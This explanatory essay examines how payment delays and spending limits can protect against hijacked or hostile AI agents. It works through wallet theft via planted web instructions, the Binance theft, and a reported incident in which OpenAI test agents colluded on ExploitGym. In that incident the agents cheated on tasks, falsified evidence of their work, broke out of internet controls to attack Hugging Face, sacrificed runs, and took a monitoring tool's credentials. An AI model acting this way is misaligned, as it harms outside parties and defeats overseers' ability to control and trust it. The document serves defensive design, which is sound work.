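Casa's arrangement also creates a delay, since a kidnapper has to take the owner from place to place to collect the keys. The trip may deter a kidnapper more than a 48-hour delay, even if it is much shorter. If travelling in public with a hostage carries a 10% chance of discovery per hour, six hours of travel is riskier than 48 hours in a hidden house at 1% per hour. The owner can also make the trip quickly in an emergency, without waiting for a timer. But Casa acknowledged that a gang could force the owner to make the same trip, and nothing on the blockchain would then stop the gang from spending the coins.

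## When does a deterrent delay suit a hijacked or hostile AI agent?

With a hijacked agent, a delay would have to deter the person controlling it, who can usually wait in safety. A hostile agent acts on its own, so the delay would have to affect the agent's choice, and the agent may have nothing it minds losing. Deterrence is therefore a weak basis for choosing how long the delay should be in either case. A delay can still prevent a loss if somebody reviews the request in time.

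### The person behind a hijacked agent

Suppose an owner gives an AI agent a wallet with €2,000 and lets it pay for things online. A thief hides instructions in web pages, and any agent that follows them requests a payment to him. He is elsewhere while the payment waits, so he risks little. He also spends very little on each victim, because one page can hijack thousands of agents.

If each hijacked agent costs an attacker €1 and its owner has a 10% chance of noticing the request in any hour, the attacker would tolerate a delay of up to about 76 hours. A 48-hour delay would therefore not deter him, but he would get the money less than 1% of the time, so the owner's average loss would fall from €2,000 to about €16.

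A spending limit works differently, by capping what the thief can take before anyone notices. The table shows the thief's average takings from one agent if he requests as much as he can every day and the owner cancels everything still pending once he notices.

| Protection | Owner notices at 10% an hour | Owner notices at 1% an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| 48-hour delay | €16 | €1,238 |
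| Limit of €50 a day | €55 | €234 |
| Both | €0.45 | €145 |

The thief takes less than the €1 he spends only when a delay and a limit are combined with an attentive owner. If the owner rarely checks, the limit is much more useful than the delay, although neither would deter the thief.

But a thief who plants instructions on a public page doesn't know which agents will read them, so one owner's precautions can't deter him. He might give up if he knew that most wallets had both protections.

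A thief who picks his target is easier to deter. Suppose he must spend €5,000 studying a company's purchasing agent to steal €20,000. At a hazard rate of 10% an hour, he would break even on average with a delay of about 14 hours. A known 24-hour delay would cut his average takings to about €1,800, well below his costs.

An agent that buys train tickets can't wait two days for each one. Its owner could let small payments to familiar sellers go through at once, and delay large payments and first payments to anyone new. Raising the spending limit would also need a delay, or a hijacked agent could raise it first. The warning about a pending payment should go to a device the agent cannot use, because an agent that manages its owner's email could delete the warning or approve its own request.

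### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An AI tool played a part in the theft from Binance, but there is no sign that it had authority to pay anyone. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers used the tool to gain control of two engineers' devices and later carried out the theft with stolen credentials. Binance described the tool's part as "compromised internal AI tooling", as quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

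ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* adds that the attackers exploited a flaw in the tool. News reports differ on what the attackers took over. ITPro and The National report that it was two engineers' wallets, while The Block and The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) report that it was the engineers' devices or systems. Control of the devices fits the rest of the story better, since the attackers still needed credentials to reach the money.

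These reports leave open whether the tool was an agent that followed the attackers' instructions or an ordinary program with access to many machines. The tool helped the attackers reach other computers, which a delay on payments by AI agents would not have stopped. The AI coding tool also mentioned in the story was probably incidental. An engineer downloaded a tampered installer in June while trying to install it.

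The case is better evidence of the attackers' patience. They waited nine days after gaining control of the devices, longer than a seven-day withdrawal delay. Binance also told reporters that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the theft was the 58th attempt and the thieves keep the roughly $3.5 billion that nobody froze, they made about $60 million per attempt. Several groups may have made the 57 failed attempts, and Binance may have missed other attempts. Still, at that rate of return an attacker can fail very often and still profit.

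AI may make it even cheaper for attackers to wait out a delay. OpenAI warns organisations not to assume that attackers have the limited attention of individual people. A robber who pays a lookout €100 an hour eventually has to give up, but software tracking a thousand pending withdrawals costs almost nothing to run for another hour.

### What does a hostile agent stand to lose?

The formula for tolerable exposure uses a prize, a hazard rate and a loss. A hostile agent's prize is its goal, such as a passing score on a test or a copy of some data. The hazard rate is the chance that a person or a monitoring program stops it in the next hour. The loss could be the end of its run, shutdown of the model, retraining, or removal of its tools and access.

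Being retrained or having its run ended early is a loss to an agent only if it interferes with something the agent is pursuing. An agent that wants one passing score loses nothing if its operator retrains the model next month. An agent with a longer-lasting aim has a reason to avoid retraining, because the retrained model might not share that aim. An agent loses a lot if its run ends early when it could still have finished its task honestly, but very little if the run was almost over.

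The prize and the loss have no natural unit here, but only their ratio matters if the agent loses nothing just by trying. The table uses an assumed hazard rate of 1% an hour.

| Loss if stopped, compared with the prize | Tolerable exposure |
|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 9.5 hours |
| Equal | 69 hours |
| A tenth as large | 10 days |
| A thousandth as large | 29 days |
| Nothing | No limit |

A 48-hour delay would deter this agent only if the prize were worth less than about 62% of the loss, while a seven-day delay would deter it if the prize were worth up to about 4.4 times the loss. The operator cannot reliably know the ratio of prize to loss, which may depend on the model's training, its instructions and how far it has got with its task.

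A deterrent delay works best against an agent that cares only about what happens during its own run. If the run ends in six hours, a seven-hour delay puts the prize out of reach, and the agent has no reason to start the wait. This fails if another agent can take over, or if the agent can leave behind a program that acts after the run has ended. OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026.

### Agents that weighed the risk

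That month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must retrieve a hidden code in one permitted way. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were hostile in that they pursued an end their operator had forbidden, although nothing suggests that they wanted to harm OpenAI.

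OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents worked out within hours what the hidden codes must be. But the agents had read in a paper about the test that a scorer would check how they got the codes and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the codes alone would have earned a perfect score, but many agents spent days trying to get round it.

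This is good evidence that an announced risk of detection can change what agents do, since this check posed no real risk. It also suggests that an agent can learn of a rule just by reading about it, whereas a robber may not notice the sign on a pharmacy door.

Some agents also compared risks with benefits. One had prepared a program to interfere with the scoring and send information to the other agents. It estimated that the interference had an under 5% chance of helping it and perhaps an over 20% chance of ruining its own task. It deleted the program minutes before handing in its work. In another case, an agent tried a risky experiment and its run ended for good. The others warned one another not to repeat the experiment and became much more cautious about similar ones.

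The risk in these two cases was that something would break, not that a guard would intervene, but the agents did treat losing their own run or score as a downside. Their written reasoning matches what they did, though it is imperfect evidence of why they did it. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on an AI model to search the records, and that model had taken part in the attack. They found no specific case of it lying, but it made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

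The agents often reasoned about how to get past security software, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human reviewers. This is discouraging for a delay meant to give a person time to look. Unless the operator tells the agents that someone will review each request, they may act as if human review posed no risk.

### Displacement, and nothing left to lose

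Most of these agents kept cheating despite the supposed check. At least 20% of those in the records showed a clear interest in altering the evidence of what they had done, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This resembles robbers moving from a guarded bank to the one next door, except that the new target was an outside company and the new offence was much more serious.

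OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up, and were more likely to break the rules when tasks were harder and when they could reason for longer. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Similarly, an agent that has to wait 48 hours for access may spend the time looking for another way to get it.

The comparison has limits because those agents faced impossible tasks, not a wait. An agent that will get access later has less reason to look for a workaround than one that will never get it. A delay may therefore cause less displacement than a refusal, provided that legitimate requests are eventually granted.

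Threats also stopped working on agents that already expected to fail. These agents believed the scorer would fail them once a code they had obtained by a shortcut appeared in their records, even if they later found an honest solution. Some became willing to sacrifice their own runs in experiments that might help the others. One had a very large budget left and at first hesitated to end its run early. After other agents urged it to go ahead, its reasoning read: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

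Some agents specialised in recruiting these volunteers and looked for ones whose budgets had nearly run out. Similarly, if making a delayed request risks shutdown, a group of agents could leave it to the member with the least to lose. The operator can make this harder by matching the penalty to the severity of the violation. An agent that expects to be shut down for any violation has no reason to avoid a second, worse one. Letting it continue with fewer tools after a minor violation would leave it something to lose.

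Instructions may influence an AI agent's behavior more than threats do. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems could drop more than 100-fold when it tested them with the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products. The instructions for its coding product encourage the model to stay within bounds. The result is preliminary, comes from the company that sells the products, and does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

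### Do agents mind waiting?

Waiting leaves a robber exposed and forces a kidnapper to keep guarding his victim. How much an agent loses by waiting depends on how the operator limits its run. OpenAI's agents had a fixed reasoning allowance, and an agent that pauses without reasoning uses little of such an allowance. But if the operator limits the run to 24 hours of clock time, the run will end before a 48-hour delay does.

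On 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their access, at least two agents decided in their reasoning to wait. One thought the service might be overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover. Neither seems to have treated the wait as a reason to abandon its task, though two cases are too few to generalize from.

A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It shows how difficult a task the model can do, but it is sometimes mistaken for a measure of patience. A model may finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes, so its success doesn't show that it would wait eight hours for a reward. A simple program that checks an account once a day can wait a year without being able to do anything difficult.

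A model's stated preference between €100 today and €120 next month may have little to do with how it acts during a task, because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing about such choices.

A more useful experiment would give agents a task with a forbidden shortcut that opens only after a delay. Researchers could randomly assign agents to versions that differ in the length of the delay, the stated chance that someone will review the request, and the stated penalty. If fewer agents started the wait when the delay was longer but the overall chance of detection was the same, they would seem to mind waiting. If only the chance of detection mattered, a longer delay would deter them only by giving reviewers more time. The researchers would also need to record whether agents that avoided the shortcut did the task honestly or found another way to cheat.

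### Does running many copies help the attacker?

Suppose 700 copies of an agent each make a forbidden request, and each request has a 1% chance of getting through. If reviewers handle each request separately, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.9%.

But having many copies hurts the attacker if the operator responds to a single alert by stopping them all. Suppose instead that each copy has only a 1% chance of alerting anyone during the wait. The chance that all 700 go unnoticed is then less than 0.1%. Having many copies still helps the attacker if the operator stops only the copy it catches.

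On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 19 July, responders began stopping the active runs and disabling the test across the research system, and on 20 July they blocked it from starting anywhere. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt a whole class of agents at once. Such a tool would make a short delay much more effective against copies of an agent, though a false alarm would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

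The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One said it joined because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, though it acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope. An operator who expects each agent to be deterred on its own should allow for this kind of encouragement.

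### How long did detection take?

The timeline of the Hugging Face attack shows how little an unwatched delay would have achieved. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reveals suspicious activity by agents, but staff let the run continue |
| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of a shared service, and staff take the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
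| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal information from Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |

A 48-hour delay that started when the agents first obtained internal information would have ended more than six days before the alert of 19 July, and a seven-day delay would have ended 31 hours before it. Only a delay of about eight and a half days or longer would still have been running when OpenAI began to stop the agents.

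Even that figure is too optimistic. The agents triggered the 19 July alert through later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If they had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done.

Hugging Face was much quicker, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A 48-hour delay that Hugging Face controlled and monitored might have been just long enough. The organisation at risk may notice an attack before the agent's operator does, so it should also be able to cancel a pending action.

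In another case, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. A 48-hour delay that nobody was monitoring would have ended at least six weeks before OpenAI knew there was anything to cancel.

A delay also probably would not have applied in either case, because it only affects requests that pass through it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by getting around controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

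### A length that gives reviewers time

Where deterrence is unreliable, the operator can base the delay on how quickly people respond. It should be longer than

time to raise the alarm + time to reach a reviewer + time to decide + time to stop the action

These times should be slow but realistic, because a delay based on average times fails whenever the response takes longer than usual. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, when many companies have fewer staff at work.

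OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert. A two-hour delay, which the targets might seem to justify, would have expired long before then. A 12-hour delay would have covered that response with about six hours left.

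OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even the slow response of 19 July would have been quick enough. But the claim comes from the company that missed the incident, and a monitor that catches a known attack may not catch a different one.

A request for a delayed payment is easier to catch than a hidden intrusion because the request itself can alert a reviewer, who then only has to decide whether the payment should go through. A few hours may be enough if the payment is obviously wrong. If it looks like an ordinary invoice, the reviewer may need to wait for other evidence, so the delay has to allow for the time it takes to detect the attack.

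More time does not help a reviewer who reaches the wrong conclusion. The staff who responded on 27 June saw the agents' messages to one another and still let the run continue. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how important those messages were. A reviewer needs to know what to look for and have the authority to stop the run.

Delays also work less well when there are too many requests to review. If 10,000 agents each make one delayed request a day and a review takes three minutes, the operator needs about 63 people working eight-hour days. With fewer reviewers, requests pile up until some delays end before anyone has looked at the request. Delays therefore suit a small number of serious actions, such as making large payments or deleting important data.

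The default when nobody responds may matter more than the length of the delay. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that proposed a risky action to the other agents, gave them about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. A delay that releases money automatically also treats silence as permission, but allows more time to object. The operator can instead block the action until someone approves it, so that an unread alert doesn't count as permission, though work may then stop over a weekend. OpenAI is working on a similar rule that would end its tests if staff failed to respond to an alert within a short time.

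The agents must also be unable to interfere with the review. In the hours between the 19 July alert and OpenAI's response, they obtained credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised it. OpenAI's report does not suggest that they used them to silence the tool, but a longer delay gives a capable agent more time to try.

### When does a deterrent length fit?

An operator can base the delay on tolerable exposure only if all the conditions in the table hold. If any of them fails, it is better to base the delay on how much time reviewers need.

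| Condition | Person behind a hijacked agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the delay before starting | Likely if he chose the target, unlikely if he planted instructions for any agent to find | Likely if the rule is in its instructions |
| Expects someone to review the request | Depends on what he knows about the owner | Uncertain, since OpenAI's agents rarely considered human reviewers |
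| Loses something by being stopped | Mainly what he spent on the attempt | Only if it values the rest of its run, its access or its future |
| Cannot simply try again elsewhere | Rarely, unless each attempt is expensive | Only if catching one copy stops them all |
| Has no easier route to the prize | Only if limits and permissions are also protected | Hard to guarantee for a capable agent |

The thief who spends €5,000 to steal €20,000 through a company's purchasing agent may meet all five conditions. He will tolerate 14 hours of exposure, so the delay must be at least that long to deter him. But he may misjudge the odds and try anyway. If nobody watches the account for the 64 hours of a weekend, the company needs a delay longer than 64 hours, or a rule that payments wait for approval.
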